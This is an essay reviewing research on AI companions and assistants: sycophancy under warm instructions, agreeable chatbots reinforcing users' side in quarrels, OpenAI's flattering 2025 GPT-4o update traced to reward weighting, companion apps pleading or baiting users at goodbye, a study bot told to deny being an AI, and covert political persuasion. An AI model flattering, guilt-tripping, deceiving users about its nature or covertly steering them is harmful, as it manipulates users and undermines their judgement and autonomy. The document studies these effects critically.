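The five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024, and companies now use more elaborate training. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to deployed systems. Messages that combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may also be rare. But real companion agents may learn from much more intimate conversations than those in the study.

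The closest test of current models varies their instructions rather than their training. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight models over five messages, for instance by insisting without new evidence that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. An AI judge separately scored whether each model was sycophantic and whether it ignored or distorted what the user had said about their feelings. The table shows failure rates for two of the models.

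| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: ignored or distorted feelings | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: ignored or distorted feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be a warm AI friend | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Be warm and accurate | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | 0.9% |

Current models can be much less sycophantic than they are when acting as warm friends, and most of the improvement doesn't require a cold manner. The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of warmth, because both sets of instructions contain similar rules about holding a position under pressure. Across the four models that received both, the warm version was more sycophantic by 5 to 18 points. The difference for GPT-6 Astra was about 5 points, and repeating the test can shift results by 3 to 5 points. Warmth may therefore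 make the strongest models only slightly more sycophantic when their instructions also require accuracy.

These rates don't describe everyday conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two scenarios for each slot in the test and preferred the one that a model had failed. They also refined the warm and accurate instructions against their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. But the test catches failures that single questions would miss, since 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, once the user had started to push.

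It is still unknown whether a frontier model becomes less accurate when a company trains it to be warm, rather than instructing it to be. In the *Nature* study, training had larger and more consistent effects than instructions. Companies could test this by asking a model the same factual questions before and after they change its personality. The questions would be in users' own words, and some of the users would be sad or mistaken.

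## Does an agreeable agent weaken people's judgement?

After a quarrel, people whose chatbot takes their side feel surer that they were right, and less willing to make amends, than people whose chatbot criticises them. A friendly tone makes no measurable difference, so a company can't fix the problem by making its agent sound colder. It is less clear that an agreeable agent leaves people with worse judgement than a neutral agent or no agent would.

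### How often do models take the user's side?

Anyone can check a warm model's error when it agrees that the Earth is flat, but it is harder to catch a model that wrongly approves of how someone treated a friend. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) uses "social sycophancy" to mean affirming a user's actions, views or self-image. For example, a model that replies "You did what's right for you" to a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" contradicts the user's words but still flatters them.

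The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They used an AI model to judge whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The rates below exclude replies that took no clear side.

| Messages | People affirmed | Models affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for everyday advice | 39% | 48% more often than people |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged wrong | 0% | 51% |
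| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | No figure | 47% |

The paper's summary rounds the first gap to 49% but doesn't make clear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. A relative increase would take the human rate from 39% to about 58%. But the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from 39%, which suggests that the gap is in percentage points and that the models' rate is nearly 90%. A typical model also took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests.

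The Reddit posts came from a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the verdict went against the poster. A model that answered at random would have sided with about half of these posters, so the 51% alone isn't evidence of flattery rather than poor moral judgement.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with people in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng argued that popular online comments and expert replies may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single comparison is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They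 had found similar results with paid online raters, but left open whether a user's friends would agree more or less than strangers do.

The choice of strangers seems reasonable to me. We expect a friend to be partial and can allow for it, but participants in the experiments often described the agreeable AI as "objective" or "fair".

### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum in which the community had judged the poster wrong but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the poster's actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or critical model in a live chat of eight turns. The agreeable model affirmed users about as often as leading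 commercial systems did.

The table shows how agreement, compared with criticism, changed people's answers on seven-point scales. Willingness to repair the relationship covers apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with tone also varied (804 people) | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
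| Imagined dispute, with the adviser's label also varied (801 people) | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real dispute (800 people) | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The live chat is closest to ordinary use, and its effects were the smallest. Average willingness to make amends, inferred from the published percentages, was roughly 4.4 out of 7 after an agreeable chat and 4.9 after a critical one, so both groups were still somewhat willing. People know far more about their own quarrels than about an imagined one, which may make them harder to sway.

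However, nobody knew who had been at fault in the real disputes. Some participants must have been in the right, and for them the agreeable model gave the better answer, so their greater confidence would not be a failure of judgement. The imagined disputes are less realistic but avoid this problem, because a large group of people had already judged the behaviour in them wrong.

These results also mostly concern intentions. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person. After criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% after agreement. The researchers did not check whether any participants later made up with the other person.

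The agreeable replies may have had this effect because they mentioned the other person's point of view less often. An agent has only one account of a quarrel, so it can't supply the other person's view, but it can prompt the user to consider what that view might be.

Participants nonetheless rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the agreeable agent. In the tone experiment and the live chat, agreement raised trust in the agent's competence by 6–8% and trust in its integrity by 6–9%. In the imagined disputes, people therefore trusted the agent more when it gave the answer the community had rejected, whereas calibrated trust would have been lower for that answer.

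### Would a colder tone help?

In the experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and tone separately. Some replies were warm and human-like, while others were neutral and machine-like, and replies of both kinds either affirmed or criticised the user's behaviour. If a user had kept a friend waiting for an hour out of spite, the four versions might look like this:

| | Warm | Plain |
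|---|---|---|
| Agrees | "I'm so sorry she hurt you. You had every right to make her wait!" | "Making her wait was justified." |
| Disagrees | "I can hear how hurt you were. I do think making her wait was unfair, though." | "Making her wait was unfair." |

Agreement raised people's sense of being right by about two points. Tone had no significant effect on that or on willingness to repair, and it did not significantly change the effect of agreement. The margin of error was about 0.3 points for agreement and probably similar for tone, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of tone, but not one anywhere near as large as the effect of agreement.

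A designer who removes the sympathy and exclamation marks from "You had every right to make her wait!" therefore keeps the harmful part, the verdict that the user was right, and takes away whatever comfort the friendly tone provided. A better revision would change that verdict but stay sympathetic.

Tone could still matter indirectly, because training a model to be warm can make it agree more. The experiment couldn't test this, since the researchers fixed what each reply said. A warm tone might also bring people back for more bad advice. Tone had no significant effect on whether participants said they would return, but they had read only one reply, and the effect could be different over many conversations.

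Plain wording might make flattery more convincing. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, tone affected one result: how much agreement raised trust in the agent's integrity. If the plain style was the baseline, as seems likely, agreement raised this trust by about 0.6 points in the plain style and by almost nothing in the warm one. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) found a similar pattern among 224 people. Changing its position to match the user's reduced trust in a chatbot that also gave compliments, but increased trust in one with a neutral manner. People may notice flattery more easily when it is effusive. The evidence is weak because Sun's experiment was small and the result from Cheng and colleagues was only just significant.

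Telling people that the adviser was an AI did not protect their judgement from the effect of its agreement. In the experiment with 801 people, AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants' trust in the adviser's integrity was 1.09 points higher, but the adviser's agreement affected both groups' judgement about equally. An agent that says it is not human could therefore mislead users as much as one they believe is human if it wrongly approves of what they did.

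Agreement had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. This might mean that an appearance of neutrality makes flattery more dangerous, but people may also call an adviser objective because it has already convinced them.

### Is an agreeable agent worse than a neutral one?

All three experiments compared agreement with criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because people often read them as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement making people more stubborn and how much came from criticism making them more willing to apologise.

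*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial test in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts with an agreeable or a neutral AI. After one conversation, those with the agreeable AI did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These questions differ from those about feeling right and making amends, but the result still suggests that criticism may account for a good part of the original effect. Cheng is one of the paper's authors, so the result doesn't come from a rival group.

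The strongest counter-evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which compared AI advice with no advice. About 1,500 US adults each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest and what tax someone owed. Most of the decisions involved real money. After saying which way they were leaning, participants either chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one, or went straight to their decision.

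Chatting with an ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people inclined to share money and people inclined to keep it by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat, even though 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. If flattery pushed people further the way they already leaned, the gap should have widened. With a more flattering chatbot, the gap narrowed less and was no longer clearly different from the gap without a chat.

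In a survey of 249 experts in the field, 82.3% had predicted a wider gap. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the gap was narrower because even a biased reply contains useful information, and because users allow for the bias they expect. In decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

The two sets of results may both be right because they involve different kinds of decisions. Someone who has just been given a tax puzzle has little pride invested in the answer, and the chatbot may supply facts that help. After a quarrel, a person has a reputation to defend, and the chatbot has only that person's account of what happened. Agreement is probably more harmful after a quarrel, but confirming this would require an experiment on real quarrels that includes a group given no advice.

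### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also studied repeated exposure by randomly assigning 1,364 US adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three versions had the same instructions on tone.

Using the agreeable agent for three weeks had no measurable effect on people's intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they might be wrong, compared with using the neutral version. It also didn't make them rate themselves more favourably against the average person. If an agreeable agent gradually makes people conceited, the effect was too slow or too weak for this trial to detect.

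The differences appeared in how people felt about others. Those with the agreeable AI were less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people. Their preference for asking friends and family rather than the AI for personal advice was also 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale. This effect appeared early and persisted, so the trial doesn't show it growing from week to week.

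The agreeable AI may have made people feel understood mainly by validating their feelings, rather than by agreeing with them. To make the neutral AI, the researchers had a second model remove any remaining "validating or affirming language". This could have deleted "It makes sense that this hurt" along with "You were right", so the two AIs may have differed in validation as well as agreement. Testing a version that acknowledged feelings but didn't endorse actions would have separated the two effects.

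According to Stanford University (2026), Cheng worries that people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations. Neither paper measured those skills, and three weeks is probably too short for them to decline.

People seem to like agreement up to a point. After 500 people tried all three versions in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that friendliness was most engaging at a moderate setting.

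### The ChatGPT update that went too far

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had changed the system prompt in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

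OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

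total score = main score + weight × predicted user rating

Suppose a candid reply has a main score of 8 and a predicted user rating of 4, while a flattering reply has 6 and 9. Each reply's total is its main score plus its user rating multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.2, the candid reply has the higher total, 8.8 to 7.8. Raising the weight to 0.5 puts the flattering reply ahead, 10.5 to 10. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though the candid reply still has the higher main score.

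None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, so they missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

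OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user data look good. Its explanation of the cause is its own early assessment, and the company doesn't specify how much each change contributed.

### What happens in real conversations?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for cases in which Claude might undermine users' judgement. Working mainly at Anthropic, which makes Claude, they analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They could rarely tell from a conversation whether this had happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it.

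The examples in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study and involve someone deciding whether to quit a job.

| Potential problem | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude misleads the user about which other jobs would suit them. | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | The user starts to put pay or titles above the creative work they really care about. | 1 in 2,100 |
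| Distorted actions | The user sends a cover letter by Claude that doesn't reflect their real motives. | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

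The most common way Claude might distort users' beliefs was by agreeing with them without good reason. In some of the worst cases, users described being watched or persecuted and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Other users asked it to judge a partner or write the exact text of a message. Some sent the message and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These rates are rough. Claude itself classified the conversations, and although more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating, the scale has only four levels. A "severe" rating would count as agreement even if a person had chosen "moderate". Because these events are so rare, a few false alarms could raise the rate a lot. But the study would also have missed anyone who acted on bad advice and never came back to mention it.

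In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which users had apparently acted against their own values got one less often than average, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false.

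The researchers also tested whether a standard preference model, which scores replies during training, favoured replies that took over the user's judgement. In 360 artificial conversations designed to invite such replies, choosing the highest-scoring reply did not much change how often they appeared. Training on such scores may therefore not cause the problem, but it can't be relied on to correct it.

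Newer models may agree less. Anthropic studied requests for personal guidance from March and April 2026 and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Overall, the study found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026).

A less agreeable agent could still weaken people's judgement, because users often asked Claude to decide for them and accepted the answer with little resistance. An agent that replies "Yes, you were wrong, and here is the apology to send" has made the judgement for the user, even though it hasn't flattered them. Asking what the user thinks they owe the other person would leave that judgement to the user.

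## Do some designs make it harder to stop or to choose freely?

People stay in a chat longer when an AI companion pleads with them or hints at a secret as they say goodbye, but not because they enjoy it more. Hidden political arguments, by contrast, barely changed people's opinions over eight weeks. Companies also have more direct power over users because they can change or withdraw an agent that people rely on.

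### When does influence threaten autonomy?

Every agent influences people, as friends and books do. If an agent suggests waiting until morning to send an angry email, the user can see the advice, weigh the reason for it and easily ignore it, so the decision is still theirs. Influence threatens autonomy when the user can't see it or its purpose, when it uses guilt or fear of loss instead of reasons, or when it makes refusing or leaving hard.

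Suppose a user types "I'm heading off now." An agent that wishes them a peaceful day makes it easy to leave. Another might reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The user can still close the app, but only by ignoring an appeal to guilt. The appeal falsely claims that the software needs the user, and it hides the company's interest in longer sessions.

Similar wording can be acceptable in one conversation and not in another. "Before you go, one more thing" is helpful if the user had asked for a reminder to take a tablet, but it is bait to keep them talking if the agent has nothing to tell them.

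### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The pleading reply comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. The researchers held short conversations with six companion apps and said goodbye after the fourth reply. They collected 200 responses from each app, and two people judged whether each response was emotionally manipulative.

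Across five companion apps, 37.4% of responses to users' goodbyes were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. A sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such responses, so a companion app can do without them.

The table shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative responses, some of which used more than one tactic. The other columns come from two later experiments.

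| Response to a goodbye | Share of manipulative responses | Average extra time in the chat | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests it is too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to be hurt or in need | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
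| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The 37.4% figure depends on a broad definition of manipulation. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone, and excluding the category of replies like this would lower the rate to about a quarter. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, so some clingy replies may have been part of a role. The researchers don't know whether the replies came from developers' instructions, from training or by accident.

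Many users would never see such a reply, because they leave without saying goodbye. In a preliminary study of three apps, only about a quarter of users said they were leaving.

### Why did people stay?

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion chatbot built on GPT-4. Participants then sent a goodbye, and Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, and nobody had told them they would earn anything for staying.

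All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People sent about 16 times as many messages after it as after the neutral reply (the researchers describe this as an increase of up to 14 times). The ratio is so large because almost everyone left immediately after the neutral reply. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

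Participants later rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people talking. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words that all five replies produced, but not the extra time, perhaps because people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

This kind of analysis is weaker than the experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. A second experiment with 1,160 people gives firmer evidence about curiosity. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. The effect was the same after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on an established bond.

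Politeness also played a part. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 43% answered courteously and 75% repeated that they were leaving, so many of the extra messages were second goodbyes. The neutral reply also ended the conversation naturally, while most of the manipulative replies invited an answer. Comparing the manipulative replies with a harmless question, such as "What are you cooking tonight?", would show how much of the effect came from manipulation.

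The result for guilt may not apply to long-term users. Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, and few people would feel responsible for a companion they had just met. Someone who has confided in the same companion for a year might find "I need you" much harder to ignore.

Manipulation can also drive customers away. In the experiment behind the table's last column, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies from an app. Replies that claimed to need the user or pretended to restrain them made people much more inclined to quit. The hint did not, even though it had kept people longest. A company that judges farewells by time spent and complaints received would therefore tend to keep the hint.

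In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says this happens because people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation. That seems too strong, because participants rated the hint as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply. They may have noticed it and not minded much. Noticing does appear to offer some protection. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reports that curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation when they saw a manipulative intent.

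Staying in one chat for an extra minute is very different from being unable to give up an app. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed posts from two Reddit forums about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction. About 13% of the posts it classified were mainly about relapse, recovery and support, so some people try to stop and fail. But people join such forums because they are worried, so they may not be typical users, and their posts can't show whether a particular design kept them coming back.

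### Learning an agent's strategies

Users rarely see the instructions behind an agent's behaviour. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when they do. Over about a month, 22 adults, mostly in their twenties, chatted with a companion called Day. They knew it was an AI, but its instructions were to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI.

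Day followed one of two hidden strategies. It either pursued a subject in depth, even if the participant tried to avoid it, or got "bored" and changed the subject. Before each session, another model used the earlier conversations to write a psychological profile of the participant, a list of memories and some goals for the next chat. One goal was to explore the roots of a participant's guilt.

Half of the participants sometimes felt that Day had its own agenda, and several changed their behaviour to spare its supposed feelings. One stopped teasing it because he felt he was being mean to someone. Another thought she had hurt Day and needed to make amends.

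In a final interview, the researchers showed participants the strategies, profiles and goals. This led all 22 to see their conversations differently. Half of them reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had believed Day noticed they were reluctant to go deeper, but its strategy at the time was never to go deep. Another now thought of Day as "the mastermind of our conversation".

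Not everyone welcomed the information or cared about it. One participant would rather not have known, because he expected to keep looking for hooks. Another compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. Most participants (16 of 22) still felt that Day had adapted to them, and participants continued to describe it as wanting things.

After seeing the strategies, 12 participants said they wanted to set limits, such as telling Day not to dig so deep when they were tired. This is probably the most useful finding for designers, because it suggests that people want to be able to change a strategy as well as know about it.

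Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent design", which lets users look at an agent's strategy and memories when they want to. This would suit both curious users and those who prefer not to know. But people who don't suspect a strategy are unlikely to look for one, so an agent might need to tell users about anything they would probably object to. The study had no comparison group and ended with the interview, so it can't show whether participants would have resisted Day more if they had known its strategies from the start.

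### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A hidden strategy could also serve a political purpose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this would work in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general assistant, which 3,160 registered voters in three US states used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

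| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The one-point shift could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In an earlier test on the same platform, about attitudes to social media, about 60% of the initial effect remained after three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times that of the hidden arguments.

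The hidden arguments failed to persuade people partly because they seldom came up. Only about 3.4% of conversations mentioned basic income, and four in ten participants never came across it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Participants whose usual conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many conversations containing the arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

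People who used the arguing version rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but they trusted and used it as much as others did theirs.

These results should lower our estimate of what a company could achieve by secretly adding a political instruction to a popular assistant. They are weaker evidence about influence on personal matters. People seldom discuss basic income with an assistant, but they may tell a companion about their partner, friends and evening plans every day. An agent that quietly discouraged people from going out would have far more chances to influence them, and this experiment didn't test that. Velez and colleagues also used a mild instruction and didn't train the model to persuade, though such training might have made it more effective.

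Visible influence can be powerful too. In the open conversation, participants could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and many still changed their minds. This kind of influence is easier to reconcile with autonomy because participants could examine the arguments and respond to them, although the arguments could still be unsound.

### When a company changes the agent

A company can also affect users by changing the agent. In early 2023, Replika began to filter erotic conversations, which had been part of many users' relationships with their companions. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the filters were "here to stay" and necessary for safety, according to the blog post *Replika your money or your wife* (2023).

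TheGamer, a games news site, reported that moderators of Replika's Reddit forum pinned contact details for suicide hotlines. This is evidence of the moderators' worry, but not of how many people were in danger. The change to Replika's erotic features also seems to have affected people who had no interest in them. One parent said that their non-verbal autistic daughter, who was already using filters, noticed a difference and "misses her friend".

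Such reactions are less surprising given how close regular Replika users felt to their companions. When Soulmate, another companion app, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services.

General assistants can cause similar distress. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It restored GPT-4o as an option within days, after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. It also reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

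In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Users also objected to having no say in which model they used. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest.

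The distress extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who felt they had lost "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning.

These posts are good evidence that some people grieved, but not of how many did. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts using a protest hashtag, and people may express themselves more dramatically in public. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months, but also only from people using the hashtag.

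It is also unclear how much a gentler ending would help. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt sad about losing an AI they had used for only a month, even though they knew the study would end. Advance notice may still give people time to save conversations, adjust their work and say goodbye. A company could test whether longer notice helps by randomly assigning users two weeks' or three months' warning and comparing how they felt afterwards.

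### Should users control an agent's tone and memory?

The case for letting users choose an agent's tone is that they know things the designer doesn't, such as whether they want to be asked questions that night. Day's users asked for this kind of control. But users may choose a tone that is bad for them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people pick an agent after trying three, more than half chose the agreeable one.

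A company could let users adjust an agent's warmth, pace and curiosity while keeping its own rules on honesty and crises. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives some support for this, since the agent's agreement affected how people judged their quarrels, but its tone did not. The company would still have to check that the agent was accurate at its warmest setting.

Safety concerns make it harder to justify keeping an old model available. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and the company said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that attachment is a safety concern when it leads users to oppose a model's retirement. A company could never fully correct a harmful model if users could always keep the old version.

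That argument justifies removing dangerous behaviour quickly, but not giving little notice when a company retires a model to save money or simplify its products. Companies can also use it to defend any unpopular change, so they should say what the danger is.

An agent that remembers what people tell it can be hard to leave, even if it never urges them to stay. Someone who has spent a year telling an agent about their family would have to start again with another. Wu cites researchers who argue that users become locked in if they can't move their data, and have less bargaining power when a service changes.

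Users can already move some of this information from one assistant to another. Velez and colleagues asked participants who had been using AI to have it write a "handoff document" describing their preferences for the new assistant to use.

Privacy is the main objection to letting users move an agent's memory to another service. The memory may contain other people's secrets, as well as guesses about the user like those in Day's profiles, and sending it to a second company creates another place where it could leak. Users should therefore be able to read, correct and delete the notes before moving them. Portability could also help someone rebuild a harmful relationship on a service with weaker safeguards, although people can already do much of this by describing the old companion to a new one.

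Portable memory would not have satisfied many of GPT-4o's supporters. They could still use ChatGPT, but they missed how GPT-4o talked. A document can carry facts and instructions to another model, but that model will still write differently. According to Wu, OpenAI continued to offer developers a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024, but not the later version that ChatGPT users had known. OpenAI could preserve exactly how that later version talked only by continuing to run it or letting someone else run it, along with any faults it had.

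## Which safeguards have been tried, and do they work?

The safeguard lawmakers most often require is a reminder that the agent is not human. It probably does little, because nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot already knows this. Telling people the agent's goal works better, at least against political persuasion. China goes furthest by forbidding companies to design agents that make people emotionally dependent. Its rules took effect only in July 2026, so it is too early to know whether users are better off.

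### Reminders that the agent is not human

Section 1702 of New York's business law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires operators of AI companions to remind users of every age that they are "not communicating with a human". Alex Bores, a state lawmaker, said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start to react as if it were a person, and that a reminder interrupts this before they become attached.

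California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators to tell adults that they are talking to a chatbot only if a reasonable person would take it for a human. It requires repeated reminders only for users the operator knows are minors. An earlier draft would have required regular reminders for everyone, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

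The EU and China have their own safeguards. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (Xinhua, 2026).

| Law | When the notice must appear | What it must convey |
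|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours if it continues | The user is not talking to a human |
| California, all users | If a reasonable person would be misled | The chatbot is artificial and not human |
| California, known minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is artificial and not human |
| EU | When people interact directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious | The user is dealing with AI |
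| China | During use, after two hours without a break, and at signs of dependence | The user is dealing with AI; take a break |

Few people will see a reminder that appears every three hours. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Most New Yorkers who use a companion will therefore get only the daily notice, which they may soon stop reading. The reminder could still be useful if it helped the people who do talk for three hours at a stretch, since they are the ones we should worry about most.

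### Could reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users that a chatbot is not human might hurt them rather than help them. Their opinion paper, "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky", appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026.

They first argue that people who feel close to a chatbot already know that it is artificial and become attached anyway. The Reddit posts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* fit this, since users who knew their companion was artificial still described feeling guilt, obligation and grief.

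UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* also argues that reminders could strengthen attachment. It says people often confide in a chatbot because they believe software won't judge or tease them. A reminder that no human is listening might therefore encourage them to confide more, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer.

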